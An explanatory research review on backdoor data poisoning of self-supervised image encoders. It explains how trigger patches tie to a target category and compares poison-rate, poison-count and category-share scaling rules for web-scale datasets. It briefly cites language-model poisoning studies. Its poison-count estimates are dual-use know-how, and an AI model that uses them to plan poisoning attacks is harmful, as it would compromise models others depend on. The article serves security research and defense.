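# Extrapolating poison rates for self-supervised image encoders from ImageNet-100 to a billion images

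## How an image encoder is backdoored and what a poison rate measures

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to classify, search for or describe the picture. Many large encoders are now trained with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, on millions or billions of images that developers collect from the web. Anyone who can post pictures online can try to get doctored ones into such a collection and so plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger.

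Researchers have measured how many doctored images a backdoor takes, mostly on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. The standard experiments poison 0.5 or 1 percent of it. SEER, an encoder from Facebook's AI researchers, was trained on a billion public Instagram images. Whether a poison rate measured on ImageNet-100 applies at that scale depends on whether it stands for a share of the dataset, a number of images, or a share of one category. On ImageNet-100, 0.5 percent of the dataset is about 650 images, or half of one category. In a larger dataset, these three measures would no longer all give the same number of images.

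### Learning from two views of one picture

The methods discussed here train an encoder without labels, so they take their training signal from the image itself. A program makes two altered versions of each image, called views, by cropping at random, shifting the colors and blurring. The encoder turns both views into embeddings, and each training step adjusts the encoder's weights so that the two embeddings move closer together. The embedding gradually loses information that changes between views, such as position, color and sharpness, and keeps what the views share, which is mostly what the picture shows.

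Pulling views together has a trivial solution, which is to give every picture the same embedding. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo v2 rule this out by also pushing different pictures apart. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, write the usual loss for two views i and j of one image as

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_m)/τ) ]

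where z is an embedding, sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, and the sum runs over all the other views in the same training batch. The loss falls when the two views of one image resemble each other more than they resemble anything else in the batch. BYOL, another common method, has no such sum. It trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

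An encoder doesn't classify images by itself. To test how useful its embeddings are, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear probe, a classifier that only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding. The probe needs few labels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) trained one on 1 percent of ImageNet-100, about 13 images per class, and another on 10 percent.

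### How the trigger gets tied to a category

Work by Saha and colleagues set the pattern for most later experiments on encoders trained on images alone. The attacker chooses a target category, say Rottweilers, and pastes a small colored square onto photographs of Rottweilers, covering about 5 percent of each picture. These images then go into the unlabeled training set.

Saha and colleagues explain that the encoder learns to detect the square because it looks almost the same in both views of a poisoned picture, so detecting it is an easy way to make the two embeddings agree. Since the square appears only on Rottweilers, its embedding ends up in the same region as theirs. The linear probe, which trains only on clean pictures, later learns to label that region "Rottweiler". A photograph of a laptop with the square on it then lands in that region, so the probe labels it a Rottweiler, but it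 labels the same photograph without the square a laptop. The backdoor is hard to notice because accuracy on clean pictures barely changes.

Some evidence supports this account. When Saha and colleagues let the trigger appear in only one of the two views, the attack nearly disappeared. Concentrating the triggers in one class matters just as much. When Wang and colleagues put triggers on a random 0.6 percent of ImageNet-100 images, the resulting SimCLR encoder sent about 1 percent of triggered test images to the most affected class, which is what chance gives with 100 classes. When they put the same number of triggers in a single class, the figure was 54 percent for one choice of class and 75 percent for another.

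Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* that the original recipe does not link the trigger strongly to the target category, because both views come from the same photograph of that category and nothing forces the trigger and the category together. Their attack builds composite pictures, so that one view tends to contain an object of the target category and the other the trigger. Using 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100 for each attack, they measured a success rate of 5.5 percent of test images for the original and 96.2 percent for the composite version. The number of poisons needed therefore depends partly on the attack, and anyone extrapolating from these results has to say which attack they start from.

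### What the attacker controls

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect backdoored encoders, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first controls all of training, including the data, architecture and code, then publishes or hands over the finished encoder. Dataset size is no obstacle to this attacker. A poison rate is mainly useful for describing the second kind, who can only contribute data.

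Most of the literature has kept Saha and colleagues' description of the second attacker, who releases images on the web and hopes that a scraper will pick some of them up. This attacker takes no part in training and doesn't need to know the architecture, the optimizer or the settings. The attacker also has no labels to falsify, which is why Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, consider these attacks harder than their counterparts in supervised learning. Wang and colleagues add a variant in which the attacker runs an unofficial download mirror and edits a copy of an existing dataset before others download it.

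The mirror operator can set any poison rate, but someone posting pictures cannot. Their rate depends on how many images they post, how many get through the scraper and the filters, and how large the developer makes the dataset. They also cannot remove clean images, whereas several of the standard experiments do so by stamping the trigger onto photographs already in the dataset.

### Count, rate and share

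Let N be the number of images in the training set, k the number of poisoned ones, and n the number of images of the target category, poisoned ones included. The poison count is k, the poison rate is k/N, and the category share is k/n. The last two are related by

category share = poison rate × N/n

and in a dataset with C classes of equal size, N/n is simply C. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes of about 1,300 images each. Saha and colleagues poisoned half of one class, which is about 650 images, or 0.5 percent of the dataset. Poisoning the whole class gives 1 percent, and no choice of images can push the rate any higher without leaving the category. The ceiling is a product of how the benchmark's makers built it. On ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images, a whole class is only 0.1 percent.

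Other benchmarks show that a poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes in the dataset. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) poisoned half of one category on STL-10, which has ten classes of 500 training images each, so its poison rate was 5 percent. Wang and colleagues used 6 percent on the ten-class CIFAR-10 and 0.6 percent on ImageNet-100, and both rates come to about 60 percent of one class.

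| Experiment | Poison count | Poison rate | Category share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet-100, half a class | about 650 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet-100, whole class | about 1,300 | 1% | 100% |
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet-1k, whole class | about 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | about 690 | 0.6% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 2,700 | 6% | 60% |
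| Qian and colleagues, STL-10 | 250 | 5% | 50% |
| Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 500 | 1% | 10% |

Within a single dataset, the poison rate, the number of poisons and the poisoned share of the target category rise and fall together. Saha and colleagues also tried lower rates and found that the attack faded out at around 0.05 percent, which they list as a limitation of the method. On ImageNet-100 that rate is some 65 images, or 5 percent of the target category. The result fits a minimum rate, a minimum count and a minimum share equally well, and each would have very different implications for a billion images. Saha and colleagues leaned toward the count, suggesting that a few hundred poisons might be enough at a low rate in a much larger dataset with more images per category, but their experiments could not test this.

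Share may matter separately. Dai and colleagues re-ran six published attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1 percent poison rate, with "truck" as the target category. Two of them, the composite attack of Zhang and colleagues and a similar earlier one, did no better than chance. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the many clean truck pictures in the training set, which they say keep the encoder from tying the category to the trigger. On this account, what matters is how far clean images of the category outnumber the poisons. But the mere presence of clean images does not defeat the attack, since Zhang and colleagues got their 96.2 percent with the target category present in the pretraining data. Their experiment had roughly two clean images of the category for each poison, while the test by Dai and colleagues had about ten. That would fit an effect of share, but the two experiments also differ in image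 size and much else, and neither varied the number of clean images while holding the rest fixed.

Category share is also hard to define for composite poisons. Zhang and colleagues needed only three reference pictures of the target category to make 650 poisons, and it is debatable whether these count as pictures of that category. For such attacks, the ratio of poisons to clean images of the category is a better guide than the strictly defined share.

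The conversion is less simple for a web collection, which has no list of classes and no balancing of their sizes. At the same poison rate, 500 poisoned images might be most of the pictures of a rare orchid but a tiny fraction of the pictures of cats. Category boundaries are also unclear. When Saha and colleagues attacked the Rottweiler class on ImageNet-1k, many of the triggered images were classified as Dobermans and other dog breeds, so the poisons had arguably targeted "dogs" as much as "Rottweilers". Their share of all dog images was far below 100 percent.

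The downstream task can also include a category that is rare in the pretraining set. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) added 700 poisoned pictures of one dish from the food photo dataset Food101 to ImageNet-100. The poison rate was about 0.5 percent, as in the standard setup, but nearly every picture of the dish in the training set carried the trigger.

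### From false positives to attack success rate

The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is the attack success rate: the fraction of triggered test images from other classes that the probe assigns to the target category. Early papers give a raw number of false positives instead. The conversion needs only the size of the test set. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 validation images, 50 per class, so 4,950 lie outside the target category, and

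attack success rate = false positives / 4,950

Tejankar and colleagues report both false positives and success rate, and their average of 1,708.9 false positives over several runs corresponds to 34.5 percent. Qian and colleagues report 2,593 false positives for the target "laptop" in one table and 52.4 percent in another, which fits the same conversion. Converting the averages that Saha and colleagues report at a 0.5 percent poison rate gives 9.3 percent for MoCo v2 (461 false positives) and 29.1 percent for BYOL (1,442). Zhang and colleagues say the original attack converts to a success rate of under 10 percent, which is true for MoCo v2 but not for BYOL.

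The denominator depends on the test set. Food101 has 101 classes of 50 validation images, so 5,000 images lie outside the target class, and the 3,127 false positives that Tejankar and colleagues counted among them give a rate of 62.5 percent. An encoder with no backdoor scores about 1 percent on a test with 100 classes and about 10 percent on a test with ten, so 13 percent is a real effect on ImageNet-100 but close to chance on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues do not say that they exclude test images that already belong to the target class. Including them can add up to one percentage point with 100 classes and up to ten points with ten.

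The share of labels used to fit the probe also affects the result. When Saha and colleagues fitted the probe on 10 percent of the labels instead of 1 percent, the average for BYOL rose from 29.1 to 37.8 percent, with the same poison rate in pretraining.

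## What four scaling rules predict for one billion images

Extrapolating to a billion web images requires assuming that an attack depends on the poison rate, the poison count or the category share. Four rules cover the main possibilities. In three of them, the required number of poisons depends only on dataset size, while in the fourth it also depends on how common the target category is.

### Growth with the size of the dataset

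Suppose an attack reaches some success rate with k0 poisons in a dataset of N0 images, and let k be the number it needs for the same success rate in a dataset of N images. A power law covers the simplest cases:

k = k0 (N/N0)^α

The scaling exponent α determines how fast the required number of poisoned images grows with dataset size. The starting point, k0 = 650 poisoned images in a dataset of N0 = 126,700, comes from the experiments of Saha and colleagues. One billion images is about 7,900 times N0, so the required number becomes roughly 650 × 7,900^α.

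Setting α to 1 gives the constant-rate rule. The attacker needs to poison 0.5 percent of the dataset at any size, which is about 5.1 million poisons at a billion images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to take linear growth seriously. The conjecture is that if the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to get a test image right, no defense can withstand more than on the order of N/m poisons in a dataset of size N. For a fixed task, that limit grows in proportion to N. But the limit applies to the best possible defense, and far fewer poisons could compromise an undefended encoder.

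Setting α to 0 gives the constant-count rule, under which 650 poisons are enough for a dataset of any size. At a billion images, that is about one poisoned image in 1.5 million.

Values of α in between give slow growth. The requirement is about 58,000 poisons with α = 0.5 and about 1,600 with α = 0.1. A square root would arise, for instance, if the poisons had to stand out from random variation in the clean data, since the sum of N independent random contributions varies by an amount proportional to √N. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fitted formulas to their experiments on fine-tuning language models and found that the required count rose roughly as log log N, which is slower than any power law. If that held for image encoders, 650 poisons on ImageNet-100 would become 800 or 900 at a billion images. Souly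 and colleagues warn that many formulas fit equally well within the range they tested, so the fit is weak support for extrapolating far beyond that range.

Experimenters chose the starting value, k0 = 650, and nobody has shown that it is the minimum. The original attack needs a larger k0 to reach a higher success rate, while a better attack, such as the composite one, can start from a smaller k0. Every prediction is proportional to k0, so halving it halves them all. Errors in α matter much more, because each additional 0.1 multiplies the prediction for a billion images by about 2.5, and raising α from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 7,900.

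### A fixed share of the target category

The fourth rule, constant category share, starts from the idea that poisons compete with the clean images of the category they target. In the standard experiment there are 650 of each. An attacker who has to keep up that one-to-one match needs

k = f × N

poisons, where f is the fraction of the dataset made up of clean images of the target category. If the category is one image in 100,000, a billion images contain 10,000 of them and the attacker needs 10,000 poisons. If it is one in a million, the attacker needs 1,000.

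| Rule | Poisons needed in a billion images | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (α = 1) | about 5.1 million | 0.5% |
| Slow growth, α = 0.5 | about 58,000 | 0.006% |
| Slow growth, α = 0.1 | about 1,600 | 0.00016% |
| Constant count (α = 0) | 650 | 0.000065% |
| Constant share, category is 1 image in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.001% |
| Constant share, category is 1 image in a million | 1,000 | 0.0001% |

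The constant-share rule also predicts linear growth for any one category. If a web collection doubles and its mix of subjects stays the same, the number of clean images to match doubles too. The rule's predictions in the table are low only because most categories make up far less of the web than the 1 percent that each class makes up in ImageNet-100. For a common subject, the rule can require more poisons than the constant-rate rule does.

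Counts of caption words suggest how wide the range is. In *Nightshade*, a study of poisoning image generators, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million web images. More than 92 percent of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04 percent of the images. "Alien" appeared with 0.0087 percent, which would mean 87,000 clean images in a billion. "Portrait" and words with similar meanings appeared with 3.28 percent, which would mean 33 million, more than six times what the constant-rate rule predicts.

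Other categories are rarer than either row of the table assumes. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined a training set whose makers had tried to balance it by collecting similar numbers of images for each of 500,000 search phrases. The average was about 1,200 images per phrase, but more than half of the phrases, such as "poke bonnet", had fewer than 50. Each of those phrases accounts for under one image in ten million, so one-to-one matching would take fewer than 100 poisons in a billion images. The rule probably fails for categories this rare, because an encoder also needs enough examples of the trigger to learn it. On ImageNet-100, the original attack had almost no effect with about 65 poisons. A realistic version of the rule would therefore add a minimum number of poisons.

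The one-to-one ratio is an assumption that comes from the decision to poison half a class. Shan and colleagues tested an image generator trained on a million captioned pictures and found that the number of poisons needed rose linearly with the number of clean images related to the concept, at about 2 percent of that number. At that ratio, 10,000 clean images would need only 200 poisons. Their attack changes what the generator draws for an ordinary word and has no trigger, so their result supports this linear rule more strongly than it supports using 2 percent for encoders.

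### Why one dataset size cannot tell the rules apart

When Saha and colleagues lowered the poison rate on ImageNet-100, N stayed equal to N0, so (N/N0)^α was 1 for every α. Runs at that size help estimate k0, but no number of them can distinguish α = 0 from α = 1.

An experiment that separates the rules has to vary the number of poisons and the size of the dataset independently. Researchers can keep the poisons fixed and add clean images, and then find out how many more poisons it takes to get back to the original success rate. If the requirement goes from k1 at size N1 to k2 at size N2, then

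α = log(k2/k1) / log(N2/N1)

Adding clean images of other categories lowers the poison rate but leaves the poisoned share of the target category unchanged, while adding clean images of the target category lowers both. Adding a random mixture also lowers both, so that experiment alone cannot separate constant rate from constant share.

The range of dataset sizes measured limits how far the result can be extrapolated. If the second dataset is twice the size of the first, a 20 percent error in the measured ratio k2/k1 shifts α by 0.26, and the prediction for a billion images is wrong by a factor of more than ten. If the second dataset is 100 times the size of the first, the same error shifts α by only 0.04, and the prediction is off by a factor of about 1.4.

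The number of poisons also has to be close to the minimum to show how that minimum changes with dataset size. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained models on captioned images and varied the dataset size while holding the number of poisons fixed. With 300 poisons, the success rate was about the same at 50,000 examples as at 3 million. With 75, it stayed high up to a million examples but dropped at 2 and 3 million. So 300 poisons were enough at every size they tried, but the minimum may still have risen, as the drop at 75 suggests.

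Larger datasets usually come with larger models, which may learn a trigger from fewer examples and so mask some of the effect of dilution. To separate the effects of dataset size and model size, Souly and colleagues also trained language models of a fixed size on half and on double the usual amount of text. Training time is a similar confounder, because training on a large image collection often makes fewer passes over the data, so the model sees each poisoned image fewer times.

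### Where the habit of quoting percentages comes from

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) covers more than 100 papers on poisoning and defenses, mostly about supervised image classifiers, which learn from labeled images. Its standard notation includes a symbol for the percentage of poisoned data. It defines indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise a model's error on all inputs, by the fraction of the training data the attacker manipulates.

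A percentage makes sense for that aim, because training minimizes an average over all examples, and a poisoned fraction ε has weight ε in that average. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and found that the loss of quality on clean text followed a power of ε. Their exponent describes how damage grows with the poison rate, whereas α describes how the number of poisons needed grows with the dataset. A backdoor doesn't have to change what the model does on clean images, so the poison rate may not determine whether it succeeds.

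Percentages are also convenient when the dataset is fixed. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of which images to poison in supervised training, sets the attacker's budget as the poison rate times the number of images, rounded down. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) lets the attacker of an image encoder poison at most 0.5 percent of the pretraining set. Both choices work for comparing attacks on the same benchmark, but multiplying the percentage by a billion causes problems. Shan and colleagues describe a common assumption based on this kind of extrapolation, that poisoning a model trained on hundreds of millions of images would take millions of poisoned images.

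Not all papers have followed this convention. An early backdoor paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), measured success against the number of poisons added. Poison rates can also have different denominators. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses "poison-rate" for the share of the target class that the attacker replaces and "effective-poisoning-rate" for the share of the whole training set.

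### Tests on supervised classifiers

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested the percentage convention directly. They kept 1 percent of the training images poisoned as they grew the dataset from 500 images to the full 50,000 of CIFAR-10, which raised the number of poisons from 5 to 500. Under a constant-rate rule, attack success should have stayed level. They tried four attacks, each in a setup modeled on the paper that introduced it. Two have no trigger and make the classifier mislabel one chosen test image, and the other two are backdoors.

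| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (no trigger) | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Three attacks became stronger, and their required count grew more slowly than the dataset, so α was below 1. The convex polytope attack collapsed, and its required count grew faster than the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that a percentage alone is not a fair way to compare attacks across datasets of different sizes.

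The clean-label backdoor had almost no effect up to 200 poisons in 20,000 images, but its success rate rose to 30 percent at 300 poisons and 68 percent at 400. This pattern suggests a minimum number of poisons, but the evidence is ambiguous because the classifier was trained from scratch, and one trained that way on a few hundred images also does poorly at its ordinary task. Each attack also worked best at the setting taken from its original paper, which was 5 poisons in 500 images for the convex polytope attack and 500 in 50,000 for the clean-label backdoor.

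Schwarzschild and colleagues then repeated the test using the same setup for all four attacks, training a classifier on top of a frozen, cleanly pretrained network. Both backdoors succeeded at most 10 percent of the time, too rarely to show a trend. As the number of poisons rose from 10 to 500, feature collision's success rate varied between 10 and 23 percent with no clear direction, roughly as a constant rate predicts. The same attack had grown stronger with dataset size in its original setup, so the exponent depends on how the victim trains as well as on the attack.

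A separate experiment in the common setup kept the dataset at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons, so the two experiments can be compared at a fixed count. With 250 poisons in 2,500 images, feature collision succeeded 93 percent of the time and convex polytope 49 percent. With 250 poisons in 25,000 images, they succeeded 14 and 2 percent of the time. A constant count therefore fails badly for these two attacks, though neither plants a trigger. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the poisons' share of a class, because the rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent while the share fell from a whole class to a tenth of one.

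Adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The poisons were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labeled 7. The rest of the training set was correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

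In the first training set, the shapes 0 to 4 never appeared without the patch, so the network could predict the label 7 from the shape alone. The clean digits removed that shortcut and left the patch as the only reliable sign of the label. Over that range, the number of poisons required fell as the dataset grew, which corresponds to a negative α. The drop came from adding images like the poisons but without the trigger, and it is unlikely to continue indefinitely. In their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisons however many clean examples they added.

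## Experiments on encoders trained on images alone

Two experiments by Saha and colleagues come closest to showing how the effect of a fixed number of poisoned images changes as the dataset grows. They attacked the same training method on ImageNet-100 and on ImageNet-1k, which is ten times larger, using about 1,300 poisoned images each time. The attack success rate was 34 percent on ImageNet-100 and 2 percent on ImageNet-1k. The experiments differ in more than dataset size, so the rest of the ImageNet-100 results are needed to judge how much of the drop came from dilution.

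### Ten targets and six training methods

The main experiment on ImageNet-100 consists of ten attacks, each with its own target category and trigger, a 50-by-50-pixel square of random colors. For each attack, Saha and colleagues used the standard dose of about 650 images and trained encoders with six self-supervised methods. Three of these methods, MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, pull two views of an image together. MSF, a relative of BYOL, also pulls an image toward the images whose embeddings lie closest to it. The table gives the number of false positives among the 4,950 validation images from other categories, with a probe fitted on 1 percent of the labels.

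| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 966 | 14 |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,869 | 35 |
| Ambulance | 103 | 916 | 2,520 |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 378 | 334 |
| Laptop | 525 | 1,823 | 1,321 |
| Goose | 352 | 2,635 | 607 |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 1,045 | 1,435 |
| Gas mask | 235 | 3,682 | 1,309 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 289 | 624 |
| American lobster | 653 | 820 | 103 |
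| Average | 461 | 1,442 | 830 |
| Average as a success rate | 9.3% | 29.1% | 16.8% |

Probes on clean encoders made only 13 to 23 such errors on average, so the attack had a real effect on all three methods. The size of the effect varied widely between categories. With the same number of poisons, MoCo v2 produced 96 false positives for pickup trucks and 1,480 for tabby cats. The most effective attacks also differed between methods. The ambulance attack was one of the two weakest on MoCo v2 but the strongest on MSF, while the Rottweiler attack had no effect on MSF, with 14 false positives against 15 for a clean encoder. Because each category had its own trigger, the results can't show whether the category or the trigger made an attack more effective. Either way, a test with a single category and trigger can give a result several times above or below the average, which is enough to create a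 false appearance of dilution or to hide real dilution.

Fitting the probe on 10 percent of the labels strengthened the attack on all three methods (BYOL, MoCo v2 and MSF). Average false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2 and 1,491 for MSF, and those from the goose attack on MSF rose from 607 to 3,379. The number of poisons an attack needs therefore depends partly on a classifier someone else fits later.

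The attack barely worked on the other three methods, which do not train a network to represent two views of an image similarly. Jigsaw trains the network to put shuffled tiles of a picture back in order, RotNet trains it to tell how far a picture has been rotated, and MAE (masked autoencoder) trains it to fill in missing patches. Poisoning raised the average number of false positives from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 for RotNet. MAE rose from 13 to 82, but its false positive rate was still under 2 percent.

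Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack exploits the matching of views. But the methods also differ in other ways. Probes on Jigsaw and RotNet embeddings classified only about 20 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 50 to 62 percent for the methods that match views, and embeddings that poor may not separate any category well enough for a targeted attack to work. MAE did well on clean images, but a linear probe trained on 1 percent of the labels worked badly with it, so the researchers retrained the whole network on the labeled images, which they say may have weakened the backdoor.

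### Fewer poisons, scattered poisons and one-sided triggers

Saha and colleagues varied the poison rate only for MoCo v2. When they poisoned the whole target category, about 1,300 images or 1 percent of the dataset, they counted 1,683 false positives on average, a success rate of 34 percent. Poisoning 650 images cut the count to 461 false positives, or 9.3 percent. The attack weakened further at 0.2 and 0.1 percent of the dataset, about 250 and 130 images. At 0.05 percent, about 65 images, the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

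Doubling the poisons from 650 to 1,300 more than tripled the false positives. The higher count could explain this steep rise, but the poisoned share of the category also grew. At 650 poisons, half of the Rottweiler images had a trigger, and at 1,300 all of them did, so a rule based on category share would also predict a jump.

Scattered poisons did no better than chance for Wang and colleagues, and they had little effect for Saha and colleagues even at ten times the standard dose. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on a random 5 percent of the images, about 6,500, to lower accuracy in general. Averaged over five triggers, accuracy on triggered images fell from 46.6 to 41.7 percent. One trigger caused most of the drop, and the other four each lowered accuracy by about four points or less.

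To test what an individual poison has to do, Saha and colleagues ran a one-view control, changing the training code so that one branch of MoCo v2 received the poisoned image and the other received the same image without the trigger. With the usual 650 poisons, false positives dropped from 461 to 52. The researchers then added another 0.5 percent of randomly chosen images with the trigger in both views, to teach the encoder what the trigger looks like without tying it to a category. That gave 47 false positives, so unfamiliarity with the trigger did not explain the drop.

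The composite attack seems to contradict this result, since it works by putting the trigger in one view and the target object in the other. The first version of *CorruptEncoder* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on that attack, gives a reason that may reconcile the two. In the original recipe, both views of a poisoned picture often show the target object, so the encoder can match them by the object and ignore the trigger. The same is true of the one-view control, where both branches received a picture of the same dog. With a good composite picture, the encoder can match the views only by associating the trigger with the object. If that is right, a poison's value depends on how often random cropping produces a useful pair of views, and two attacks with the same poison count can differ greatly in how many useful pairs they supply.

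Saha and colleagues also tested a defense on encoders trained at the full 1 percent poison rate. They used only clean images to train a new network to imitate the backdoored one. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as the clean set, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1 to 44.6 percent. With 5 percent of ImageNet-100, the defense still removed nearly all of the backdoor, but accuracy on clean images fell to 32.1 percent.

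### ImageNet-100 against ImageNet-1k

On ImageNet-1k, Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler picture, again about 1,300 images, and trained MoCo v2 on the whole set. The probe, fitted on 1 percent of the labels, classified 1,013 of the 49,950 triggered validation images from other categories as "Rottweiler", a success rate of 2.0 percent. With a clean encoder, the probe made 52 such errors, or 0.1 percent.

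Three of the scaling rules give different predictions for this run. It had the same poison count and category share as the strongest ImageNet-100 run, but a tenth of the poison rate.

| Rule | Predicted success on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|
| Constant count | 34%, as with 1,300 poisons on ImageNet-100 |
| Constant category share | 34%, as with a fully poisoned category on ImageNet-100 |
| Constant rate | under 9.3%, as with 130 poisons on ImageNet-100 |
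| Measured | 2.0% |

At face value, only the constant-rate rule or slow growth with a fairly high exponent fits. Some of the obvious objections are weak. An unlucky choice of target probably doesn't explain the 17-fold fall. The ImageNet-1k result is a single run with one category and one trigger, but the same pair was typical on ImageNet-100, where it gave 458 false positives with MoCo v2 against an average of 461. Training length probably doesn't explain the fall either, since Saha and colleagues describe one recipe for MoCo v2, with 200 passes over the data, which would show each poisoned image the same number of times in both runs.

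The number of categories is a more serious problem. The probe chooses among 100 categories on ImageNet-100 and among 1,000 on ImageNet-1k, where more than a hundred are dog breeds. The five categories that drew the most triggered images were all dogs, including Doberman and Rottweiler. An encoder that had learned to associate the square with that type of dog would score well with coarse labels and badly with fine ones, though the backdoor would be equally strong in both cases.

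The accuracy figures indicate how many errors went to categories other than the target. On triggered images, the probe on the clean ImageNet-1k encoder was right 25.07 percent of the time and the probe on the backdoored one 19.47 percent, a loss of 2,800 correct answers in a validation set of 50,000. At most 1,013 of those can have turned into "Rottweiler", so at least 1,787 went to other categories. On ImageNet-100, with the same category and trigger and 650 poisons, the loss was about 560 correct answers, and 458 images went to "Rottweiler". The success rate therefore reflects most of the damage on ImageNet-100 but a much smaller share of it on ImageNet-1k.

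Counting lost answers instead of false positives changes the picture considerably. With the Rottweiler pair, 650 poisons on ImageNet-100 cost the probe 24 percent of the answers it would have got right on triggered images. On ImageNet-1k, 1,300 poisons cost it 22 percent. So a dataset ten times larger needed about twice as many poisons for similar damage, and the formula for the scaling exponent gives

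α ≈ log(1,300/650) / log(1,300,000/126,700) ≈ 0.3

The false positives give a much less precise estimate of α. On ImageNet-100, 65 poisons had almost no effect and 650 reached a success rate of 9.3 percent, so a rate of 2 percent would take a number between the two. The same rate took 1,300 poisons on ImageNet-1k, which puts α between about 0.3 and 1.3. Starting from 650 poisons, an α of 0.3 predicts about 9,600 for a billion images, and an α of 1 predicts 5.1 million.

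Neither estimate is very reliable. Lost answers include any confusion that the trigger causes, whether or not it helps the attacker, and a probe with 1,000 fine categories may be easier to push into a wrong answer than a probe with 100. That would make the damage on ImageNet-1k look too large and α too small. False positives have the opposite bias because they leave out every triggered image that the probe classified as a Doberman.

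An experiment on smaller images shows how much the number of categories can matter when the amount of data is fixed. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues ran the original patch attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 10 categories in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. They poisoned 1 percent of each, or 500 images.

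| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 33.2% | 4.2% |
| BYOL | 46.2% | 6.3% |
| SimSiam | 53.1% | 4.9% |

With no dilution, attack success fell by a factor of 7 to 11 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The factor is about the same after subtracting the success expected by chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100. The two datasets differ in their images as well as their number of categories. Still, the fall is large enough to account for much, though perhaps not all, of the 17-fold drop between ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-1k.

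These results are also evidence against the category-share rule. The 500 poisons made up a tenth of the target category on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100. Under that rule, the attack should have done better on CIFAR-100, but it did far worse. Li and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, CTRL, whose trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. It reached 85.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 68.8 percent on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, 61.9 and 42.3 with BYOL, and 74.9 and 83.9 with SimSiam, so the tenfold change in share made no consistent difference.

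A second attack on ImageNet-1k supports the same conclusion. Saha and colleagues chose ten categories of cat, including Persian cats, tigers and jaguars, and poisoned a tenth of the images in each, again about 1,300 in total. Five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats, including the top three, which were Egyptian cat with 1,538, tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. Egyptian cat alone drew more triggered images than Rottweiler had, though only about 130 Egyptian cat images were poisoned. The researchers do not give the counts for a clean encoder, and this too is one run. But if an attacker needed as many poisoned images as clean ones in a category, the attack should have failed.

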